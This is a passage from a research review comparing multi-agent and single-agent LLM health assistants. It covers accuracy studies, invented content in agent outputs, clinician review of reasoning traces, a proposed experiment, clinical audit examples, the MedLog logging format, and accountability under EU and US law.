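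It is fairer to compare the designs using the prompts that suit each best. On that basis, several agents with guidelines scored 0.035 to 0.094 higher than one agent with short questions for four models, and 0.011 lower for Llama. The single agent with Qwen-30b and short questions had the highest recall in the study. It found 80.6 per cent of the warning signs, compared with 79.6 per cent for the agents with guidelines, but raised more false alarms. Wu and colleagues consider even their best F1 too low for clinical use.

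Like the study of workloads, this study left out a relevant comparison. It did not test a single agent given the seven guideline prompts one after another, so the benefit may come from asking one well-defined question at a time rather than from using several agents.

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains in a broader test. It compared OpenManus, an open-source agent system, with Llama-4, the model it ran on, and with other models. In 214 simulated consultations, Llama-4 alone reached the right diagnosis 51.4 per cent of the time, compared with 48.1 per cent for OpenManus as supplied and 60.3 per cent for a version given medical instructions and encouraged to use its tools. That version's accuracy was not statistically significantly different from Llama-4's, but it used nearly 12 times as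 many tokens and took about twice as long.

OpenManus scored significantly higher than Llama-4 on 862 hard multiple-choice questions (30.3 per cent against 23.2) but used about 100 times as many tokens. GPT-4.1 scored 28.8 per cent without any agents, which was not significantly different from OpenManus's score. OpenManus could also browse the web and run code, so its gain over Llama-4 may not come from dividing the work among agents.

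The evidence was already mixed in 2025. *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested several multi-agent systems on four kinds of medical task. On licensing exam questions, the best multi-agent system scored 85.25 per cent, while a single model that reasoned step by step several times and took the most common answer scored 89.90 per cent. Conventional machine learning beat both designs at predicting patients' outcomes from hospital records.

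The multi-agent systems did better at longer tasks, such as building a statistical model from patients' data. On one hospital's dataset, OpenManus built a correct model in 41.67 per cent of tasks and the single LLM did so in 8.33 per cent, which is consistent with five and one out of 12 tasks. The single LLM produced no result in half of the tasks. Again, tools may explain much of the difference. The single LLM wrote its code from a description of the data, while Zhu and colleagues note that such multi-agent systems can often run code themselves.

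Most of these results come from models that are old by late 2026. Newer models may handle long contexts and several sets of instructions better, which would weaken the case for dividing work among agents to improve accuracy. The claim that dividing the work improves explainability needs separate evidence.

### Claims of better interpretability

Wu and colleagues write that splitting the work among specialist agents "enhances interpretability", but their results compare only the systems' classifications with the specialists' labels. They also built an application that displays the agents' reasoning, but leave evaluating it to a future study.

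*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, measured faults in the text of the recommendations. The multi-agent system had a lower rate of invented content than a standalone model (20.6 per cent against 33.6) and omitted relevant content less often (24.5 against 38.5). Both improvements are important for safety. The paper illustrates the system's reasoning with step-by-step traces of representative successes and failures. In one failure, the system identified the relevant details but reached the wrong conclusion because of something it had made up. A reader can see the mistake in that trace, but a chosen example can't show how often clinicians would notice such mistakes.

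*An intention-oriented multi-agent dialogue system for patient-centered decision-making* (Liu and Xiao, 2026) compares ChatGPT with a multi-agent system that answers questions about Graves' eye disease, which is linked to an overactive thyroid. Eight doctors used the system on a set of patient cases, and eight others used ChatGPT. On average, the doctors rated the interpretability of the system's decisions 9.1 out of 10, compared with 6.2 for ChatGPT. These ratings reflect the doctors' impressions, and the study didn't test whether they understood a decision correctly or could spot a bad one.

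Two worked cases show why the doctors may have liked the system. In one, a patient taking prednisolone asks why he can't have radiotherapy instead. The system looks up the evidence on each treatment and adds up fixed scores, from +8 for the strongest support to −8 for a reason to rule the treatment out. Each treatment has one supporting argument worth 2 points. The patient also has high blood pressure, which counts as a reason to rule out radiotherapy, so radiotherapy's total is 2 − 8 = −6. The reply cites the guideline about high blood pressure.

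This explanation is faithful because the sum determined the answer. But the three "agents" are a simple statistical classifier, the program that adds up the scores, and a set of sentence templates. None of them is a language model, and a single program that used the same scores would be just as easy to explain. The comparison with ChatGPT therefore provides little evidence about dividing a language model's work among agents.

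### What happens when people read the records

Although a few come close, no published study appears to have asked clinicians or patients to review both multi-agent traces and single-agent answers and then measured the errors they found, the time they took or whether they trusted the right answers.

The closest comparison is *CHORAL* (2026), which tested a multi-agent system against a single agent for assessing the likely course of patients' mental health from patient-generated data. Clinicians rated the multi-agent system higher for helping them see alternative interpretations (by 1.16 points), find grounds to challenge its judgement (by 0.61), and tell which parts they could rely on and which they needed to check (5.11 against 4.61). They said that with the single agent, they had to work out for themselves which parts of the assessment they disagreed with.

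This is evidence for the multi-agent design, because reviewers need to be able to challenge a judgement. But clinicians can feel well equipped to find errors and still miss them. One participant trusted the multi-agent version more because it did not seem to have "jumped straight to one answer", but a system could give that impression even when its answer was wrong.

*Within the MDT Room* (2026) presents a system in which agents debate the diagnosis of rare diseases. Clinicians interviewed for the paper found reasoning harder to follow when it was spread across several agents. To address this, the system separates each agent's output into the evidence it cites, the inferences it draws and the hypotheses it supports.

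Long records are a problem outside medicine too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, people missed errors when reading a list of an agent's steps with summaries, and long lists overwhelmed them. Many participants redid the task themselves instead of relying on the record. A clinician can't always redo the task, because the patient may have gone home or the watch data may be unavailable.

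Careful readers can find errors in these records. Liu and colleagues checked OpenManus's reasoning by hand against the patients' records and found 728 invented facts across 208 of the 214 consultations. The system had made up test results or assumed answers that the patient never gave. In 149 consultations, at least one invented fact influenced the diagnosis. Diagnostic accuracy was not significantly different in those consultations, so a reviewer who checked only the final diagnoses could easily have missed the problem. The researchers did not report a similar count for Llama-4 working alone, so the result shows that keeping the reasoning is useful, but not that it has to come from an agent system.

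### Structure without separate agents

Multi-agent systems usually produce more structured records than the single agents in these comparisons, with named steps, separate pieces of evidence and an intermediate result for each part of the task. Any gain in explainability may therefore come entirely from this structure helping the reader, rather than from dividing the work among agents.

Some evidence suggests that an assistant can be made interpretable without multiple agents. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared traces from OpenAI's o3 model when it used tools with traces in which it only reasoned. Physicians preferred the traces with tools in 84.13 per cent of 315 cases, which the researchers attribute to the visible tool use and the evidence that physicians could verify. The study needed only a single model, though it measured stated trust rather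 than errors found. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, similarly concludes that coordinating agents is not the only way to achieve interpretability, since some image models can highlight the relevant part of a slide in a single pass.

*Output Discipline Sets the Floor* shows how far a single agent can take this idea. The system makes one model fill in a table with a row for each possible diagnosis and a column for each piece of evidence. In each cell the model judges whether the evidence supports the diagnosis (+1), opposes it (−1) or is irrelevant (0). The total for diagnosis h is

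S(h) = Σ f(h, eⱼ)

where f is the value in the cell and eⱼ is the jth piece of evidence. A diagnosis survives only if its total is above zero and a key piece of evidence supports it. The model may reach a conclusion only after ruling out at least half of the candidates, and then it has to choose the survivor with the most support.

A health assistant could use such a table for a user who is always tired:

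| Possible cause | Partner notices pauses in breathing | Bedtime is regular | No caffeine after 10 a.m. | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Irregular schedule | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Late caffeine | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Two of the three causes are ruled out, so the assistant may conclude that sleep apnoea is most likely and advise the user to get tested. A clinician who disagrees can point to a particular cell in the table, or notice that it has no row for depression or anaemia, without needing to know which agent wrote each part.

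The researchers tested the system on 200 cases from traditional Chinese medicine, in which practitioners match signs such as the pulse and the look of the tongue to named syndromes. The results depended on how reliably each model produced a usable answer without help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often ran out of tokens before answering. The system raised its score for identifying syndromes from 0.289 to 0.556 out of 1, but lowered it from 0.866 to 0.781 on the cases the model could already answer reliably. Qwen3-32B always gave a usable answer on its own, and the system lowered its score from 0.551 to 0.464. A developer with a reliable model might therefore have to give up some accuracy to get a record that is easier to check.

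The logs helped the developers find faults. In one case, the agent gave a child with kidney disease a diagnosis that belongs to insomnia and wasn't among the candidates. The developers traced the error to a guide they had written for insomnia cases and loaded for every patient. Advocates of multi-agent design promise this kind of error tracing, but here the developers did it with a single agent's log. However, removing the guide did not significantly improve the scores. The people reading the logs had also built the system, and the researchers don't report a test with independent reviewers.

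The table may also not always explain the answer. Removing the requirement to fill it in, while keeping the rest of the system, did not significantly change the scores of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Individual answers may have changed without significantly affecting the average. But the model may also have settled on its answer before filling in the cells to match, in which case the table would not show how it reached that answer.

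Dividing the work among agents could help with this problem, because an agent that judges the evidence without seeing anyone's preferred diagnosis can't adjust its judgement to fit it. That is the best argument against the rival explanation, although a developer could also hide the diagnosis from a single agent by clearing its context between steps.

Neither a multi-agent nor a single-agent design reveals what happens inside the model. Anthropic has trained language models to answer questions about their own activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, but its interpretability team still writes that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally.

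### An experiment to separate division from structure

To find out whether separate agents help reviewers, researchers would have to vary the structure of the record and the division of the work independently, much as Wu and colleagues varied prompts and designs. The four resulting versions would use the same model, tools and patient data, and log every input and output.

| | Free text | Labelled fields |
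|---|---|---|
| One agent | Writes its reasoning however it likes | Fills in the request, data, calculation, evidence, draft and final check |
| Several agents | Send one another ordinary messages | Fill in the same fields, each agent completing its own |

The single agent should have access to the whole conversation, and each specialist only to what its job requires. Otherwise, Xu and colleagues' proof implies, the two designs would differ little except in the agents' names.

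Let Y be the share of faults that reviewers find. The two effects of interest are

structure = Y(one agent, fields) − Y(one agent, free text)

division = Y(several agents, fields) − Y(one agent, fields)

If the rival explanation is right, the first will be large and the second close to zero. A clearly positive result for the second would mean that separate agents help reviewers in a way that good records alone do not. The second could also be negative, because a multi-agent record may contain more text and more handoffs to check.

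The cases should include faults that arose naturally as well as planted ones, since Guo and colleagues' results suggest that planted faults are easier to find. They should also include sound answers, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would be credited with finding every fault. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) offers a model for this mix. It gave clinicians 50 records of an agent diagnosing abdominal conditions, balanced between right and wrong diagnoses. Each record showed what the agent observed, thought and did at each step.

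Reviewers would decide whether to accept each answer and, if not, mark the faulty step. Researchers could then measure justified trust as

J = P(accept | sound) − P(accept | faulty)

A reviewer who accepts 90 per cent of sound answers and 40 per cent of faulty ones scores 0.5, while one who accepts everything scores 0, however confident they feel. To test whether finding a fault leads to a repair, the researchers should also make the reviewer's suggested change and rerun the case several times.

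Time also matters. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a randomised trial in which 92 physicians made treatment decisions. Help from GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes to each case. A busy clinic might not accept the extra time for that improvement on every answer it audits. Researchers should also record reviewers' experience, since *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that senior clinicians checked the system's evidence more actively than junior ones.

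The experiment would be large but feasible. If reviewers found 50 per cent of faults with one version and 60 per cent with another, researchers would need about 385 reviews of faulty answers per version, or 1,540 across the four versions, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each clinician reviewed 20 faulty answers, spread over the four versions and mixed with sound ones, the experiment would need 77 clinicians. It would probably need somewhat more, because reviews by the same person tend to be similar.

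Researchers could first run a much simpler test, using a single set of structured logs and changing only the labels. Half of the reviewers would see "coach agent" and "data science agent", while the others would see "advice step" and "calculation step". If the ag
names make reviewers trust the answers more without helping them find more faults, then some of the apparent transparency of multi-agent systems comes from the labels.

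## What clinical audit requires and which design supplies it

People already rely on health assistants, so clinics and companies can't wait for such an experiment to check them. They can use clinical audit to compare care with set criteria, and incident review to find the causes of a single harmful event. Both methods are older than language models, and much of the evidence they need is unrelated to agents.

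### Auditing one criterion

Suppose a company wants to know how its assistant responds when users mention waking up breathless. Its audit team sets a criterion that the next reply must ask about the symptom or recommend a medical assessment, and a standard that 95 per cent of replies should meet it. A clinician can set both without knowing how the assistant works.

The team then draws a random sample of 200 conversations in which users mention the symptom. Clinicians read each user's message and the reply, and find that 170 replies (85 per cent) meet the criterion. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 79 and 89 per cent, so the assistant falls short. The team would measure a single-agent assistant the same way.

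Agent-level records can even mislead the team at this stage. In a multi-agent assistant, the coordinator may label each question, and sampling the conversations labelled "symptom" would be a quick way to find relevant cases. The results might look like this:

| Coordinator's label | Conversations | Replies that met the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 150 | 147 (98%) |
| Sleep coaching | 50 | 23 (46%) |
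| All | 200 | 170 (85%) |

A team that sampled only the "symptom" conversations would conclude that the assistant had passed, because the coordinator's mistakes would have kept most of the failures out of the sample. The team therefore has to select cases by what users wrote. It should also read a random sample of conversations, since a keyword search will miss users who describe the symptom in unusual words.

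Next, the team uses the multi-agent records to look for the causes of the 30 failures. The coach wrote 27 of the bad replies. In 21 of those cases, the coordinator's message to the coach left out the breathlessness. In the other 6, the coach received the information and still gave only sleep tips. If the log contained the agents' names but not their messages, the team would probably blame the coach for all 27 and rewrite its instructions, even though most of the failures began with the coordinator.

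A single agent normally receives the user's whole message, so no coordinator can drop the symptom. That leaves fewer possible causes, but the team may not be able to tell from the log which one applies. The model may have overlooked the breathlessness, treated it as unimportant or followed an instruction to keep to the user's question. If the developers had made the agent list any symptoms before it wrote its advice, the team could tell whether the list omitted breathlessness or the reply didn't address it, much as it could with the multi-agent log.

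In either design, sorting the failures shows where the information disappeared, but not whether restoring it would have changed the reply. To find out, the team could forward the users' full messages to the coach in the 21 cases and run each case several times. If an automated tool does the sorting, the team should check the results, because such tools often pick the wrong step.

When the developers then make a change, a multi-agent design can limit its effects. A new line in the coach's instructions won't directly affect questions that never reach the coach. In a single-agent assistant with one set of instructions, a line about breathlessness might also make the model more cautious about diets or exercise. But most of the failures in this example came from the coordinator, which handles every question. Changing its instructions could affect the whole assistant, so the developers would have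 to retest as widely as they would with a single agent.

Finally, the team draws a new sample of 200 in the same way, and 188 replies (94 per cent) meet the criterion. The improvement is probably between 3 and 15 percentage points, but the assistant still falls just short of the standard. The team should also check whether the assistant now sends more people to a doctor unnecessarily.

If the company switched to a newer model between the two samples, the audit can't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new instructions. The records therefore need to include which versions of the model and instructions produced each reply. A multi-agent assistant has more versions to record because developers may update its agents at different times, such as the coach in March and the coordinator in April.

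### Reviewing a single incident

Suppose one of the 21 users whose breathlessness never reached the coach goes to hospital two weeks later with heart failure. An incident review would establish what the user wrote, what information the assistant had, what it replied and what the user did next. The reviewers would need the original records, including what was in the assistant's memory when it replied, because a rerun might produce a different reply.

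In the multi-agent log, the coordinator's message would quickly show reviewers where the assistant dropped the symptom. A single-agent log might show only that the model received the full message and replied with sleep tips.

But the reviewers must also ask why nobody caught the fault before it reached a patient. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, discuss a triage tool that underestimates the urgency of symptoms reported by one group of patients. The developers may have had too little data on that group or tested the tool on too few of its members. The hospital may have chosen the tool for its speed and then monitored it poorly. Correcting the model would not fix the hospital's part of the problem, so Yang and colleagues would also change purchasing standards and give patients access to human review.

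No agent's log would contain causes like these. In the breathlessness case, the developers may never have tested the coordinator on questions that mix a symptom with a request for coaching. An earlier user may have reported the same fault to a support team that had no one to pass the complaint to. The reviewers would have to find this out from test plans, emails and interviews, whichever design the company had chosen.

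An incident review also can't show how common a fault is. The company would need an audit to learn whether it had failed one user or one in seven.

### A common record for medical AI

Audits are easier if different systems keep the same kind of record. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared format, MedLog, modelled on computer systems' standard event logs. Each call to an AI model creates one record with nine fields.

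| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, event ID, protocol version and optional links to related events |
| Model instance | The model and its version |
| User identity | The person or program that called the model |
| Target identity | The patient, claim or other subject of the output, if there is one |
| Inputs | The data, prompts and instructions that the model received |
| Internal artifacts | Optional details such as reasoning, retrieved documents and messages between agents |
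| Outputs | What the patient or clinician saw |
| Outcomes | What happened afterwards, where known |
| User feedback | Ratings and comments |

A MedLog record starts when the model is called, so it exists even if the model fails to answer. The software adds the other fields as they become available. In the heart failure case, somebody could attach the hospital admission to the record of the sleep advice two weeks later. Clinical auditors need this kind of link to learn whether advice helped or harmed people, and neither agent design provides it.

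The basic record works for both single-agent and multi-agent assistants. Either can log its reply as one event, or log each call to the model and link the calls with a run ID. The "user" in a MedLog record can be a program, so when the coordinator calls the coach, the record can name the coordinator as the user and include its message under inputs. If the developers instead log the assistant's whole reply as one event, the coordinator's message appears only if they fill in the optional field for internal artifacts.

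Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four places.

| Place | What the AI system did | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted severe tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions about patients' notes for reports on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
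| New York | Predicted which patients would miss appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

In Bern, doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. In the records, 16.5 per cent of all alarms came in the first hour, at a similar rate whether or not the patients later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending doctors the alarms from that hour. These steps follow the audit cycle from complaint to measurement to change, but Noori and colleagues don't report a second measurement to show what the change achieved.

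The Bern records also revealed a fault that the doctors couldn't see. Among patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours, the predicted risk averaged 0.18 when their last laboratory test was less than two hours old but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A low score could therefore mean that the data were out of date, although a doctor might take it to mean that the patient was stable. An earlier test had found only a minor effect of this kind, but it had excluded times when key measurements were missing.

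In Ho Chi Minh City, the system kept sending alerts while patients were recovering, perhaps because its training data contained few recordings from that stage. In New York, the system's predictions became less accurate during severe weather. It also predicted that patients would miss 31.7 per cent of evening appointments, when they missed 58.5 per cent. Evening appointments made up only 0.07 per cent of the records, so the overall accuracy figure would have hidden this error.

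The San Diego system was the only one of the four that used an LLM. It asked the model the same question several times and took the most common answer. On average, pairs of answers agreed 95.4 per cent of the time. Agreement was lower when the model had to interpret free text. When it considered whether a patient had already left hospital, it gave conflicting answers for 36.6 per cent of those patients. Reviewers can use these figures to find doubtful answers, but the figures don't measure accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

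None of the four systems was a multi-agent assistant. The researchers found these problems by comparing inputs, outputs, times and outcomes, which any design can record. The pilots are therefore good evidence for keeping a common record, but they did not test whether agent-level traces add anything to it.

*SIM-UT*, the test of health chatbots on WhatsApp, comes closer to an audit of a health assistant. Explaining the missed emergencies required records beyond the transcripts, but those records described the routing around a single chatbot, not a team of agents.

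Detailed traces take up space and contain private information, so MedLog lets organisations choose when to keep them. They can store every trace, a random sample or only those from risky cases, and can store more after an update. This choice may matter more to a reviewer than the number of agents. If the company in the breathlessness example kept a random 5 per cent of its traces, the team could still score all 200 conversations from the basic records, but it would probably have traces for only one or two of the 30 failures. An incident review would have a 5 per cent chance of finding the trace it needed.

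Keeping traces only for risky conversations could be worse. If the assistant decides which conversations are risky, it may discard the trace whenever it fails to recognise a symptom, and those are the conversations a reviewer most needs. A company could avoid this by keeping all traces for a few months, then deleting those not followed by a complaint or hospital admission.

### Who answers for the harm

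If the log proves that the coordinator left out the patient's breathlessness, reviewers have traced the error to a model and its instructions. They still have to find out who wrote the instructions, who approved them and who was supposed to notice when they failed, because the coordinator is a program and can't compensate the patient, lose a licence or explain itself to a court.

An agent's name in the log is more useful when different organisations supply the agents. If a hospital buys its medication agent from one company and its coordinator from another, the name identifies the supplier, provided the system verifies each agent's identity. If one company built the whole assistant, every name identifies the same supplier.

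Xie and colleagues argue that multi-agent systems make responsibility harder to assign. Legal and professional rules usually assume that investigators can trace harm to a particular person or tool, but in a multi-agent system there may be no single agent whose output explains the result. Later agents may also treat an early mistake as established fact. Xie and colleagues collect possible remedies from the literature, including recording agents' messages in readable language, protecting logs against tampering, and requiring explanations of the coordinator's work as well as each model's. They add that a secure log is useful only if it contains enough detail.

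The review summarizes arguments and doesn't measure how often investigators fail. Xie and colleagues found 115 records and included 21 articles, eight of them reviews. The articles differed too much for a direct comparison of their findings. The review therefore shows that "compound opacity" is a common concern, but not that a well-logged multi-agent assistant is harder to investigate than a single-agent one. In the breathlessness example, the reviewers can find the fault because the company kept the messages between agents. If it hadn't, those messages would be a source of opacity.

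Health professionals expect to be blamed anyway. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany about AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Both groups thought that they could delegate a task but would remain responsible for it. One doctor said that blaming the AI would be no excuse, because "the responsibility is still there".

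The participants wanted to be able to trace and audit what such systems had done. They also expected checking to create extra work, which could use up the time that automation had saved. One nurse feared that people would stop questioning a system because it usually worked. The interviews suggest that many health professionals would not have time to read a long multi-agent trace. They don't show how professionals would use one, because the participants had volunteered for the study and were mostly describing expectations rather than experiences.

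It would be unfair to hold a doctor responsible for the coordinator's omission if the doctor saw only the final advice. Sarangi and Datta (2026) argue in *Legal Frameworks for Governing Generalist and Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* that responsibility should depend on how much control each party had over the risk, what it claimed about the system and whether it could have prevented the harm. Clinicians would answer for judgements they were realistically equipped to make. Hospitals would answer for choosing, integrating and monitoring the system, and developers for faults such as defective designs, misleading claims and unsafe updates.

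Many people use a health assistant at home, with no clinician or hospital involved. Under Sarangi and Datta's principle, the developer would then bear most of the responsibility, because the user has no practical way to discover what the coordinator left out.

Yang and colleagues want organisations to settle these questions before using a system. They propose a document that names who is responsible for each of seven tasks: developing the model, integrating it, testing it locally, monitoring it, reviewing incidents, training users and suspending the system. The document would also describe how one party hands over to the next and where staff should report harm. In the breathlessness case, the reviewers could learn from it who had integrated the coordinator and who had the authority to turn it off.

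This would do more to establish responsibility than recording an agent's name in a log, and a single-agent assistant needs it just as much. But nobody has yet shown that it works. Yang and colleagues say their framework needs testing and could produce too much paperwork. A company could also name a person for each task without giving them the time or authority to do it.

### What the law requires

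The European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

Article 12 doesn't mention agents, prompts or messages. The only systems for which it lists specific log contents are certain ones that identify people biometrically. One developer of a multi-agent health assistant could reasonably conclude that it has to record the coordinator's messages, because nobody could trace a dangerous omission without them. Another might record only the questions and replies and argue that this is enough.

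Technical standards could settle the matter, but most aren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

The logging rule doesn't apply yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A health assistant that is neither a medical device nor on the Annex III list may not have to meet the logging rule at all.

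An assistant released before the relevant date may also be exempt, because the rules for high-risk systems will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Requirements for medical devices could also become lighter. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out changes to the medical device laws and to the AI Act's list of regulated products. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported that medical devices would move to a section of the list with fewer duties under the Act. The 2026 regulation made that move for machinery but not for medical devices.

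In the United States, several agencies share oversight of health AI, but none oversees a system from development through everyday use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, another office sets transparency rules for decision-support software in certified health record systems, and the Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive claims. The paper reviewed 22 studies and the federal rules, and identified unclear accountability as one of four main gaps.

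US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, note that intensive care systems often don't qualify for this exemption, for example because they support urgent decisions.

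This condition concerns the medical grounds for a recommendation, not the structure of the software. A doctor could check "The patient wakes up breathless, and this guideline recommends an assessment" against the patient's notes and the guideline, but couldn't check "The medical expert agent recommends an assessment" because it gives no medical grounds. A single agent can supply the patient's details and the guideline just as well as a team of agents can. The exemption applies only to software for health professionals, so it doesn't cover an assistant that advises patients directly.

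The security rule of the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires another kind of log. Organisations such as hospitals and insurers must record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. Such a log can show that an assistant opened a patient's medication list at 10.42, but it doesn't have to show what the assistant did with the list. Noori and colleagues point out that the access logs of health record systems don't capture the use of AI models. A consumer app may fall outside HIPAA, even if its users upload their medical records.

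Access logs could still support one of the better arguments for separate agents. If each agent has its own account and permissions, the log can show that the data science agent opened the list and the coach did not. If the agents share one account, the log is no more informative than it would be for a single agent.

Sarangi and Datta argue that current rules concentrate on models and often overlook the coordinator. In their hypothetical case, a chest scan shows a small lump in the lung and the coordinator retrieves an outdated guideline on follow-up. The model that found the lump may have worked perfectly, but a regulator who tested only that model would not learn how the system chooses its guidelines. Sarangi and Datta therefore want regulators to treat coordination as a separate layer of accountability, and developers to record every prompt, retrieved source, tool call and intermediate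 output.

Freyer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about intensive care. Regulators approve individual devices with defined purposes, but a system that coordinates many devices and AI tools can behave in ways that depend on how they interact. A hospital could connect several approved products using a program that no regulator has approved to choose between them.

The argument is weaker for an assistant that one company sells as a single product. Article 12 applies to the whole AI system, so if the assistant is high-risk, its coordinator is covered too. The 2026 regulation includes "Agentic AI" in the categories that testing bodies must use when they apply for permission to assess high-risk systems. But the law doesn't yet specify what a coordinator's log must contain.

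A rule aimed only at coordinators would also miss some of the same faults in single-agent assistants, such as retrieving an old guideline. Sarangi and Datta's list of things to record would suit both designs because it follows the steps that lead to an answer, however many agents carry them out.
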